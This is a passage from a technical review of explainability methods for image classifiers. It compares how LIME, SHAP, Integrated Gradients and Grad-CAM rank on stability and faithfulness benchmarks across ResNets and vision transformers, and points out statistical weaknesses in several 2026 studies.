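| $x_3$ (Integrated Gradients) | 100% | 86% | 75% | 14% |
| $x_4$ (LIME, equal weights) | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |

At a radius of 2, $x_4$ has the best stability rate. The positive prediction needs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, and adding two features to $x_4$ can't supply all three. For $x_1$ or $x_3$, one of the seven possible additions completes the product and restores the original prediction, which counts as a failure in the stability rate.

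The last column reverses the order of the methods. If a selection does not give the original class, any addition that leaves the selection's class unchanged also fails to recover the original class. At most a share $1-\tau_r$ of additions can then recover it, so a higher stability rate makes the explanation worse in this case.

Xue and colleagues call an explanation consistent if the model predicts the same class from the selected features alone as from the complete input. Their main results count only explanations that are both consistent and stable, but the later stability rate doesn't require consistency. Reporting the share of consistent selections next to each rate would need just one extra comparison per photograph.

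The condition probably matters most on ResNets, where missingness bias can produce an unrelated class when three quarters of the patches are hidden. A ResNet that labels such a photograph "maze" may still do so after ten more patches are revealed, which would give the explanation a perfect stability rate. On the vision transformer, the published examples of a sea turtle, a goldfish and a cardoon all started from consistent selections, but three examples can't show how common consistency was across 2,000 photographs.

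### What mild smoothing changes

Jin and colleagues can estimate the stability rate without smoothing, but they found that mild smoothing often raises it. They call smoothing mild when $\lambda$ is at least 0.5, which is too weak to guarantee stability beyond a single patch. On 200 photographs and 200 tweets of at least 40 tokens, the improvement was clearest for the two ResNets, and RoBERTa gained more than the vision transformer. The gains were largest at small radii. They note in the draft that more smoothing did not always give a higher rate.

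Any function of which features are visible can be written as a sum of weights, one for each group of features that counts only when the whole group is visible:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}w_T.$$

For the four-feature function, the group $\{x_1,x_2,x_3\}$ has a weight of 12, and the single features $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 3.5. A random mask leaves a group of $|T|$ features complete with probability $\lambda^{|T|}$, so smoothing turns the sum into

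$$\tilde f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}\lambda^{|T|}w_T.$$

At $\lambda=0.9$, smoothing reduces the weight of a single feature by 10% and that of a group of five by 41%. It therefore most weakens large groups, which can suddenly change a prediction when the last member appears.

At $\lambda=0.8$, the complete input of the four-feature function scores about 9.3, which is still above 8, so the prediction remains positive. But $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ without $x_4$ now score only 6.5. Adding up to two features to SHAP's selection can no longer make the prediction positive, so the selection's rate rises from 86% to 100%, even though the selection is unchanged and still gives the wrong class. At $\lambda=0.5$, the complete input scores about 3.5, so the classifier no longer gives its original positive prediction either.

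Jin and colleagues also prove in general that if the original classifier's stability rate is at least $1-Q/\gamma$, the smoothed classifier's rate is at least $1-\lambda Q/\gamma$. Here $Q$ depends on the weights of groups of hidden features, and $\gamma$ is how far the output can move before the class changes.

This is weaker evidence than it may appear because it concerns a lower bound, which is uninformative if $Q$ is larger than $\gamma$. The theorem also uses the same $\gamma$ for both classifiers, although smoothing usually changes it. For example, suppose a two-class model adds up the contributions of the visible patches and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Smoothing multiplies every total by $\lambda$, which doesn't change any prediction or stability rate. The distance to the boundary shrinks by the same factor as $Q$, so the bound wouldn't improve either with the correct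 $\gamma$.

The experiments are therefore the better argument for mild smoothing. They show that the smoothed models changed their predictions less often as more features appeared. But they used random selections of a quarter of the features rather than those chosen by LIME or SHAP, so they don't test whether smoothing helps an attribution method find better features.

### Other thresholds

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the stability rate is sensitive to the threshold and to how features are masked, and that they tried only square patches and the top 25%. Raising or lowering the threshold could change how the methods compare. A smaller selection shows the model less of the image, so its prediction may depend on which patches are added next. A much larger selection would include most of the important patches even if the ranking were poor, making the methods harder to distinguish, and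 selecting the whole photograph would give perfect stability without showing which patches matter.

The only direct evidence on selection size comes from a small test that appears in Jin and colleagues' draft but not in the later preprint. It used ResNet18 and 50 photographs, with between 20 and 120 randomly chosen patches visible at the start. The stability rate rose with selection size at radii of both 20 and 40. Without smoothing, the gains shrank as the selection grew.

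So a rate for 49 patches can't be compared with one for 20 or 100. The test included no attribution method, so it can't show whether LIME and SHAP would keep their lead at another threshold. No one seems to have published the full comparison at several thresholds. That comparison would require no new explanations, because the existing scores already rank all 196 patches.

A stability rate also treats the selected features as fixed. LIME and SHAP estimate their scores from random masks, so a second run on the same photograph may put different patches in the top quarter. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use hypothesis tests to check, with high probability, whether the $K$ highest-ranked features are the true top $K$. The selection will tend to be least certain near the cut-off. If the model is almost tied between two classes, exchanging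 a few patches there could change the stability rate considerably.

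## Whether results on residual networks carry over to vision transformers

Jin and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP outperformed Integrated Gradients on residual networks and on a vision transformer when they revealed hidden patches around each top-quarter explanation. Three benchmarks from 2026 cover more methods and networks, and test whether a method that does well on one kind of image classifier also does well on another. They score each method separately, for example by whether it points at the object in the photograph, so they can't show whether the methods agree with one another.

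### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact outlines of the objects. Two methods use a transformer's attention and work only on ViT-B/16, the standard vision transformer, so only the other 11 can be compared across networks. Those 11 include LIME, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, occlusion, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM.

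The other six transformers depart from the standard design. Swin-B, for example, lets each patch attend only to patches in the same window, and MobileViT combines self-attention with convolutions. EfficientViT-B1 and B2 use linear attention, which takes less computation to mix the patches.

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network and calculated Spearman's rho between the rankings for all 28 pairs of networks. The average was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), compared with the zero expected for unrelated rankings. For ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, rho was only 0.17. The researchers conclude that rankings transfer "only weakly and partially".

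These rankings use only the Pointing Game, which checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution is on the object. Recalculating the correlations from the published Pointing Game scores gives the same 0.35 and 0.17 and shows which methods account for the low values.

| Networks compared | Rho, all 11 methods | Rho without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 pairs, average | 0.35 | 0.60 |
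| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location by a ratio of higher derivatives. Without these two methods, the ranking on ResNet-50 predicts the ranking on EfficientViT-B2 very well. Keeping all 11 methods but leaving out the two EfficientViT networks similarly raises the average to 0.63. So the average is weak largely because Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ fail on the EfficientViT networks.

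Grad-CAM's peak fell on the target in 98% of photographs with ResNet-50, 93% with ViT-B/16 and 55% with EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues trace EfficientViT's low score to linear attention, which spreads information so evenly that the last layer's features hardly vary across the image. Grad-CAM builds its map from those features, so it has little to distinguish the object from the background. On 20 photographs, the features' relative variation was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin-B.

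Grad-CAM++ also failed on ViT-B/16, scoring 49% compared with 97% on ResNet-50. When every patch influences every other, the denominator of its weights can come close to zero, and dividing by it amplifies tiny errors. Consistent with this, Grad-CAM++ behaved almost exactly like Grad-CAM on Swin-B, where attention is local.

LIME, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP don't depend on a late layer in this way, so the 0.35 probably overstates the problem for someone choosing among them.

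### What the Pointing Game measures

The target in the Pointing Game is the smallest upright rectangle around the object, not the object's outline. In these photographs the rectangle covers 59% of the image on average, so a randomly chosen pixel would fall inside it about 59% of the time. Nishankar and colleagues measured 61% with random points. A score of 0.64 is therefore close to chance.

A method can score 1.00 without tracing the object, as long as the pixel with the highest attribution always falls in a large central rectangle. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98, which makes them hard to tell apart.

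Nishankar and colleagues also used the exact outlines. Their second score is the share of a map's total attribution that falls on the object:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i\in\text{object}}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}.$$

The objects cover 18% of the image on average, so a random map scores about 0.18. No method scored above 0.60 on any network, and Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51.

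They calculated this score for only six methods, all based on gradients or Grad-CAM. For those six, the average correlation between networks is 0.28 with the Pointing Game and 0.37 with exact outlines. Between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the correlation rises from 0.56 with the Pointing Game to 0.82 with exact outlines, mainly because Grad-CAM++ moves from last to second on ViT-B/16. Its highest pixel is often outside the object, but much of its map is still on the object. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation is −0.09 with either score, so Grad-CAM's failure there doesn't depend on the rectangle.

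Neither score directly measures faithfulness, since a network may rely partly on the background.

### LIME, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP

Nishankar and colleagues did not test LIME, Integrated Gradients or GradientSHAP against the exact outlines. For these three methods, the table gives Pointing Game scores, with and without the correction for chance that Han and Kim use, and Max-Sensitivity, which is the largest change in a map across a few slightly altered copies of the image (three here). Lower Max-Sensitivity is better.

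| Measure | Network | LIME | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Pointing Game | ViT-B/16 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Pointing Game, corrected for chance | ResNet-50 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Pointing Game, corrected for chance | ViT-B/16 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Max-Sensitivity | ResNet-50 | 1.31 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Max-Sensitivity | ViT-B/16 | 1.68 | 1.11 | 1.42 |

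LIME locates the object best on both networks and is the least stable on both. The three methods rank in nearly the same order on each network, but the gaps between their scores differ. In the Pointing Game, they score almost equally on ResNet-50, while on ViT-B/16 the highest-scoring pixel of an Integrated Gradients map is only slightly more likely than a random pixel to fall inside the rectangle around the object.

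This doesn't necessarily make Integrated Gradients a poor explanation of ViT-B/16. The Pointing Game uses one pixel out of 50,176, so a single noisy value can decide the result. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so such noise affects it much less. Summing the Integrated Gradients scores within LIME's superpixels, as Garreau and Mardaoui did, would make the comparison fairer.

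Some of the scores may also rest on fewer photographs than the stated 1,000. For five of the eight networks, 53 of the 55 Pointing Game scores end in an even digit, such as 0.88 or 0.90. A test on 50 photographs would produce that pattern, but with 1,000 about half the scores should end in an odd digit. Both EfficientViT networks show the pattern, while ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 don't. With 50 photographs, a score near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.07. Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 to 0.55 is far larger than that, but the data would not show that Grad-CAM does worse than chance.

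### Why faithfulness correlation barely separated the methods

Nishankar and colleagues also measured faithfulness, using faithfulness correlation. This test masks a random set of features, adds up their attribution scores and records the change in the model's output. It repeats this with other random sets, then calculates the correlation between the sums and the changes. A faithful method should have a high correlation.

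Every average was close to zero, from −0.072 to 0.085 across all methods and networks. A statistical test found no evidence that any method differed from the others ($p = 0.57$). The paper limits this result to the standard procedure with the settings it used, and leaves open whether other settings would reveal differences between the methods.

The settings probably explain much of it. Each set contained 224 features, less than half a percent of the image, and masking so few scattered pixels may hardly affect the output. They also used only 20 sets per photograph, instead of the software's default of 100. If two quantities are unrelated, the correlation across $n$ pairs has a standard deviation of about

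$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{19}} \approx 0.23.$$

The correlations for individual photographs had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25, which is what pure noise would produce. The test is therefore not evidence that the 11 methods are equally faithful, on ResNet-50 or any transformer.

Averaging over 1,000 photographs should reduce noise of this size to about 0.007. The published averages vary by about 0.03, roughly what averaging over 50 would give, which is another sign that the sample was smaller than 1,000.

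### Eleven methods on photographs and medical images

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and they used only its image network, which is a vision transformer like ViT-Base. They tested on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical image collections, including tissue samples, retinal images and CT scans.

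The 11 methods include Integrated Gradients and several variants of it, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and occlusion, but neither LIME nor SHAP. Kowsar and colleagues ranked them on six measures and averaged the ranks:

- Insertion and deletion are the areas under the curves that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced.
- PIC and AIC restore the highest-scoring regions of a blurred image. PIC tracks the model's confidence and AIC tracks whether it predicts the right class.
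- Infidelity measures how far the scores mispredict changes in output.
- Sensitivity is the largest change in the map under small changes to the image.

SmoothGrad ranked first overall on ResNet-50, but 11th on ViT-Base and seventh on CLIP. Grad-CAM ranked fourth on ResNet-50, first on ViT-Base and second on CLIP. Occlusion ranked third on ResNet-50, fifth on ViT-Base and first on CLIP. Integrated Gradients ranked in the lower half on ResNet-50 (eighth) and ViT-Base (ninth), and fifth on CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that users should choose a method to suit the network and the type of image.

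Ten of the 11 datasets are medical, so these overall ranks are weak evidence about photographs. SmoothGrad's average rank on ImageNet was 4.50 for both ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. Its overall rank fell because of the medical images, such as the retinal collections, where its average rank went from 2.33 to 7.58.

In the medical comparison, the networks differ in the source of their weights as well as in architecture. The medical "ViT-Base" may also have a different design from the ImageNet one. Guided Backpropagation, one of the 11 methods, changes how gradients pass through ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, so in a network without ReLU it gives the same result as the plain gradient. The two methods scored exactly the same on the ImageNet ViT-Base for insertion, deletion and PIC, but their scores differ on most medical datasets, which suggests that the medical network contains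 ReLU.

### Which rankings changed on ImageNet

The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives the raw scores needed to check each measure separately. The table shows Spearman's rho between the ImageNet rankings on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base.

| Measure | Rho, all 11 methods | Rho without Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| PIC | 0.76 | 0.92 |
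| Infidelity | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Deletion | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Average rank over six measures | 0.28 | 0.71 |

Guided Backpropagation has the best average rank on ResNet-50 and the worst on ViT-Base. It drops because it has nothing to act on in this transformer, where it is the same as the plain gradient. Removing it raises the correlation of the average ranks from 0.28 to 0.71. As with Grad-CAM on EfficientViT, much of the apparent failure to transfer comes from a method that relies on a particular part of the network.

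How well a ranking of attribution methods carries over also depends on the measure. The insertion rankings on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base are almost the same, while the sensitivity rankings are nearly unrelated. Grad-CAM has the best insertion score on both networks, but its deletion rank improves from last on ResNet-50 to fourth on ViT-Base.

Several features of the data make the average ranks less reliable than they look:

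- PIC and AIC have identical values in the published tables, although their definitions differ, so one result counts twice.
- Infidelity hardly varies between methods. On CLIP, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient appear to produce the same maps, yet they score 0.143 and 0.139, which puts them at least two places apart.
- Occlusion has a sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50. The paper attributes this to its fixed sliding window, but the same window gives 0.467 on ViT-Base.
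- The summary and the supplement disagree. Grad-CAM's average rank for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 2.67 in one and 4.50 in the other. The best method for CLIP on ImageNet is SmoothGrad in the summary and a variant of Integrated Gradients in the supplement.

CLIP and ViT-Base gave different rankings. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training because their paper describes both networks as using patches of 32 × 32 pixels. However, the supplement names a version of ViT-Base with 16 × 16 patches, which divides an image into 196 patches rather than CLIP's 49, so training is not the only difference between the networks.

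### Does a method agree with itself when the image changes?

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) tested whether a method gives similar maps for an image and an altered copy. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise or compressed it. If the predicted class changed, they discarded the pair, because the explanation should change when the prediction does. Kowsar and colleagues' sensitivity measure has no such filter.

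They tested Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME on ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Three measures compare the two maps:

- Structural similarity compares the averages, variation and patterns of the maps within small windows.
- The rank score is Spearman's rho, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 by the formula $(\rho+1)/2$.
- The salient-region score is the Jaccard index of the 100 highest values in each map.

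The last measure does use a top-$k$ cut, but it takes only the top 100 values, or 0.07% of the 150,528 in a map (one for each pixel and colour channel). The top quarter would contain 37,632. The table gives the ImageNet results, averaged over networks and types of change, with the ordinary rho calculated back from the rank score.

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank score | Ordinary rho | Jaccard index, top 100 | Average of the three scores |
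|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM is first on every measure, but LIME's position varies. LIME is second on the top 100, third on rank, and last on structural similarity and on the average. It is also second on the top 100 and last on the average for the other two image collections, CIFAR-10 and COCO. Keeping only the highest values therefore changes the ranking.

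That change is hard to interpret because LIME's highest values are tied. The software divided each image into about 100 superpixels, each covering an average of about 500 pixels, or 1,500 values across three colour channels. The top 100 values will usually all come from one superpixel, so the sorting procedure decides which of its tied values to include. Using the top quarter of values instead would include about 25 superpixels and could change how the methods rank.

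The rescaling also inflates the rank scores. Two unrelated maps score 0.5, so the 0.603 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a weak correlation of 0.21. Grad-CAM's 0.93 is still high, but its maps start from a coarse grid (7 × 7 on ResNet-50), and enlarging such a grid gives a smooth map that small changes barely affect. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest the same explanation and point out that a stable method can be consistently wrong.

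Part of LIME's instability may come from its random masks, since the benchmark has no repeat runs on unaltered images.

### Problems with shifted and rotated images

Rotating or shifting an image moves the object, and a good explanation should move with it. The benchmark compares the original and new maps position by position, without first undoing the rotation or shift. Suppose a method's 100 highest values form a small spot on a dog's nose. If the image shifts by 20 pixels and the spot follows the nose exactly, the two spots don't overlap and the Jaccard index is zero. The finding that rotation makes explanations less stable than noise does is therefore partly due to how the benchmark compares the maps.

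The filter also removed nearly all the data under some changes. On average, only 0.1% of predictions passed it after the shift, 0.8% after the brightening and 1.0% after the compression, compared with 34.5% after noise and 30.9% after rotation. According to the supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, scores from conditions with less than 0.1% of pairs remaining are based on very little data.

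These rates are inconsistent. The averages by type of change imply an overall rate of about 13%, but the averages by image collection imply about 35%. The paper also states that every condition kept at least 553 pairs, but the highest rate for shifted images, 0.6%, would leave only 240 of the 40,000 ImageNet photographs.

ImageNet is the most informative of the three collections because, on the other two, the methods explained predictions that had little to do with the correct labels. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each network's final layer with one for 80 classes but did not fine-tune the networks, so the new layer was apparently untrained. For CIFAR-10, they enlarged the small images sevenfold and used ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

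Grad-CAM had the highest average score on every network and dataset, and the paper concludes that the choice of method affects stability more than the choice of network. The differences between networks are less certain because the reported scores are inconsistent. On ImageNet, the text gives Grad-CAM scores from 0.790 for ResNet-50 to 0.829 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, but the reported average over all four networks is 0.722, which is lower than any of the individual scores.

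### Opposite results on the same network

Nishankar et al. and Kowsar et al. both measured how sensitive attribution methods are to small changes in ImageNet photographs, and the two studies have five methods in common. This overlap makes it possible to compare the effect of changing the network with that of changing the study. The studies may scale the measure differently, so only the order within each column matters.

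| Method (lower is more stable) | ResNet-50, Nishankar | ResNet-50, Kowsar | ViT, Nishankar | ViT, Kowsar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.58 | 1.94 | 0.40 |
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 0.48 | 2.69 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.35 | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

On ResNet-50, the two studies rank the five methods in opposite orders (rho = −1). On the vision transformer, their rankings are also negatively correlated (rho = −0.7). Within each study, the rankings on the two networks are weakly positively correlated, with a rho of 0.1 for Nishankar and colleagues and 0.4 for Kowsar and colleagues. Five methods are too few for precise estimates, but here the details of the study affected the rankings more than the network did.

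Random noise could explain SmoothGrad's reversal. Nishankar and colleagues fixed the random seed, so SmoothGrad may have added the same noise to the original image and its altered copies. If Kowsar and colleagues drew new noise each time, the maps would differ even for identical images, but neither paper tests whether noise caused the reversal.

The choice of software can matter as much. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with a simpler implementation and 100 photographs, its average sensitivity was 0.27 instead of 1.94. With the lower figure, Grad-CAM is the most stable of the four methods in the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, followed by Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME. Nishankar and colleagues found the same order on ResNet-50, and it matches the suite's overall ImageNet scores. With the higher figure, Grad-CAM would be the least stable of the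 four on ViT-B/16.

### Differences that the benchmarks don't separate

None of the three benchmarks isolates the effect of architecture. The networks in the largest benchmark range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many as ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate architecture from size. All three studies use ready-made networks, which can differ in training data and procedure. A cleaner test would be to train a residual network and a transformer of similar size in the same way, then apply the same software and settings to both.

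The benchmarks also don't measure how much the methods agree with each other. On text, Neely and colleagues found much lower agreement on DistilBERT than on a recurrent network. Agreement could likewise be lower on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, even if the methods ranked the same by quality on both. For instance, LIME and Integrated Gradients could keep their ranks but select patches that overlap less.

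None of these measures keeps the top quarter of features, either. The Pointing Game keeps one pixel and the stability suite keeps 100 values, while most of the other measures use the whole map or ranking. The maps already exist, so averaging them over the same 196 patches and comparing the top 49 would show whether LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree less on a transformer than on a ResNet.

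## Whether faithfulness tests agree on the best method

In recent comparisons, different faithfulness tests often agree on the best method when one is well ahead. But the ranking of familiar methods such as Integrated Gradients depends heavily on how the test works, especially on what it substitutes for the features it removes. This matters when LIME and Integrated Gradients disagree about a prediction, because the usual advice is to use whichever is more faithful, and that works only if different tests rank the same method first.

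### From pixel-flipping to large benchmarks

Pixel-flipping is an early form of the deletion test. In 2016, Samek and colleagues made it a standard score by averaging the drop in the model's output over all steps. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, which retrains the model on the masked data, and found that many popular methods did no better than random importance scores. M4, a 2023 benchmark, applied common tests to image and text models.

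In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues criticise M4 and similar benchmarks for averaging normalised scores from several tests, because the average hides disagreements between the tests. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest on one test was often ranked lowest on another.

Klein and colleagues compared 17 methods using 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness. For each method, they checked whether its ranks on different measures varied less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks of KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP usually varied less than random ranks. The ranks of occlusion and gradient times input did so in only about 27% of cases, where chance alone would give 10%. These results cover the robustness and simplicity measures as well as the faithfulness ones. In one example, the faithfulness measures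 gave LIME similar ranks but gave Integrated Gradients very different ones.

### Fifteen methods on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

Some recent versions of Integrated Gradients replace the straight line from baseline to input with a curved path taken from an image-generating model. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested whether the curve helps by comparing fifteen methods on photographs from ImageNet and from collections of pets and flowers. The classifiers were ResNet-50 and PVT-v2-B2, a vision transformer that processes images at several resolutions. The curved paths gave no consistent advantage. Kavak and Wachinger's own method, which averages ordinary Integrated Gradients over 16 baselines of random noise, performed best overall.

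They used nine measures: five for faithfulness, three for whether the map points at the object, and one for whether it changes with the class. The faithfulness tests were deletion and insertion curves, faithfulness correlation (which Nishankar and colleagues also used) and two others:

- **Faithfulness estimate** masks groups of features in order of their scores and calculates the linear correlation between scores and changes in output.
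- **Monotonicity correlation** does the same with a rank correlation.

The 15 methods do not include LIME or KernelSHAP. The closest method to SHAP is GradientSHAP, which the paper calls Expected Gradients. The table ranks six of the 13 versions that ran on both networks, using the published averages across all three collections.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Monotonicity correlation |
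|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 16 noise baselines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GradientSHAP | 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 10 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 13 | 6 | 12 | 11= | 6= |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 12 | 11 | 10 | 13 | 13 |

The same method ranks first on four of the five tests, and ordinary Integrated Gradients ranks in the bottom four on all five. The rankings of the methods in between differ much more. Across all 13 versions, deletion has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the faithfulness estimate but only 0.08 with monotonicity correlation. *DocXEval* (2026) reports a similar split on models that read documents, where infidelity and a monotonicity test did not correlate with the other faithfulness tests.

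GradientSHAP beat ordinary Integrated Gradients in 28 of 30 comparisons, which covered five tests on three datasets and two networks. Integrated Gradients did better in the other two, the faithfulness estimate and monotonicity correlation for the transformer on the flowers dataset.

The results also differed between the networks, which the averages don't show. The method with 16 noise baselines won 14 of 15 tests on the transformer but only 9 of 15 on ResNet-50. For flowers on ResNet-50, four different methods won at least one of the five tests. The noise-baseline method won on deletion and faithfulness correlation, the absolute gradient on insertion, gradient times input on monotonicity correlation, and GradientSHAP on the faithfulness estimate. Despite winning on insertion, the absolute gradient ranked fourth from last on deletion.

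The five tests may agree on the overall winner partly because they all replace masked pixels with the average colour of the training images. On the study's scale, where black is −1 and white is 1, ImageNet's average colour is between −0.19 and −0.03 in each channel. The noise baselines average zero, so they are much closer to this colour than the black baseline of ordinary Integrated Gradients is. Kavak and Wachinger chose the average colour to avoid matching the black baseline, but this may have given their own method an advantage.

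### How the fill changes the winner

A linear model shows why the fill matters. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$ and the input is $(5, 1)$. Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 5 for $x_1$ and by 3 for $x_2$, so a deletion test with a zero fill gives higher scores to methods that rank $x_1$ first, as gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all do. With the same model and explanations, a test that instead lowers the chosen feature by 0.5 reduces the output by 0.5 for $x_1$ and by 1.5 for $x_2$. The plain gradient, which ranks $x_2$ first, then scores higher than the other three methods.

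Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove the zero-fill result for all linear models and give a related result for random noise. They also ranked more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 with 11 different fills. The deletion ranking depended strongly on the fill, and it was similarly unstable on a vision transformer.

The insertion ranking was much steadier, but that doesn't necessarily make insertion a better test. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that the network represents very differently from its training images. Picard and colleagues think insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly bring the image's representation back towards those of the training images. For deletion, most of the score came from images closer to the training data.

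In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) tested a new way to replace selected pixels, called Adversarial Information Masking. It first computes small changes to the whole image that make the network misclassify it, then copies the changed values into the selected pixels only. They compared this with filling in zeros and with interpolating from neighbouring pixels, on three convolutional networks (including ResNet-50) and three image datasets. They did not test LIME or SHAP.

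Each map gets two scores. The top-first score is the average loss of accuracy when the highest-ranked pixels are masked first, and the bottom-first score is the average accuracy that remains when the lowest-ranked pixels are masked first. Hsieh and colleagues scale both by the loss from masking the whole image, and higher is better for both.

| Fill | Top first: Grad-CAM | Top first: Integrated Gradients | Top first: random | Bottom first: Grad-CAM | Bottom first: Integrated Gradients | Bottom first: random |
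|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.724 | 0.672 | 0.527 | 0.808 | 0.721 | 0.473 |
| Interpolated | 0.800 | 0.702 | 0.535 | 0.783 | 0.724 | 0.487 |
| Zeros | 0.762 | 0.843 | 0.763 | 0.788 | 0.542 | 0.226 |

When pixels are replaced with zeros, Integrated Gradients has the best top-first score of all eight methods, while Grad-CAM does no better than random. With the other two fills, Integrated Gradients drops to sixth and seventh. Scattered zeros may be especially damaging, as black patches were for the ResNet in Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests. That would favour a map that highlights scattered pixels over one that highlights a single smooth region, as Grad-CAM's does.

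The ranking of methods also depends on whether the most or least important features are removed first. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the rankings from these two tests had a correlation of −0.62 when removed features were replaced with zeros, so the tests tended to favour opposite methods. The correlation was 0.49 with adversarial values and 0.76 with interpolation.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the adversarial fill is more reliable. It gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 settings across images, sound and brain recordings, although interpolation was more consistent on all three ImageNet networks. They also check that random scores give matching top-first and bottom-first curves. For images, passing this check is little evidence of reliability, because reversing a random order gives another random order and the curves should match on average with any fill. The best overall method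 for images is also less clear than the paper's summary suggests, since a variant of Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM itself by 0.728 to 0.724 on the top-first score with the adversarial fill.

### Signed and absolute scores

Hsieh and colleagues compared signed scores with their absolute values only on sound recordings and brain recordings (EEG). The table gives the average gap in accuracy between bottom-first and top-first removal, where a larger gap is better. A spectrogram is an image of a sound's frequencies over time.

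| Data | Fill | Signed gradient | Absolute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound spectrograms | Adversarial | 0.003 | 0.427 |
| Sound spectrograms | Interpolated | 0.657 | 0.367 |
| Sound spectrograms | Zeros | 0.267 | 0.228 |
| EEG frequencies | Adversarial | 0.258 | 0.145 |
| EEG frequencies | Interpolated | 0.232 | 0.203 |
| EEG frequencies | Zeros | 0.718 | 0.489 |

For spectrograms, the signed gradient looks useless with one fill and excellent with another. A signed ranking puts strongly negative features at the bottom, so bottom-first removal removes them early. If the network depends on them, accuracy drops immediately and the gap shrinks. For EEG frequencies, signed scores did better with every fill. Hsieh and colleagues point out that taking absolute values can distort a wave-like map by doubling its apparent frequency.

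Kavak and Wachinger's results show that signs matter for photographs too. On ResNet-50, the signed gradient beat the absolute gradient on deletion but lost to it on insertion for all three collections. So dropping the signs from a map can improve its result on one standard test and worsen it on the other. The two versions have identical faithfulness estimates and monotonicity correlations in all six settings, which suggests that those tests ignore the sign.

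### Removing or keeping features before retraining

The signs of attribution scores may also explain ROAR's surprising results. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) repeated ROAR on three small image collections, using a different convolutional network for each. When they removed 90% of the features, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random scores. When they instead kept the top 10% and retrained on those, Integrated Gradients came first on all three collections.

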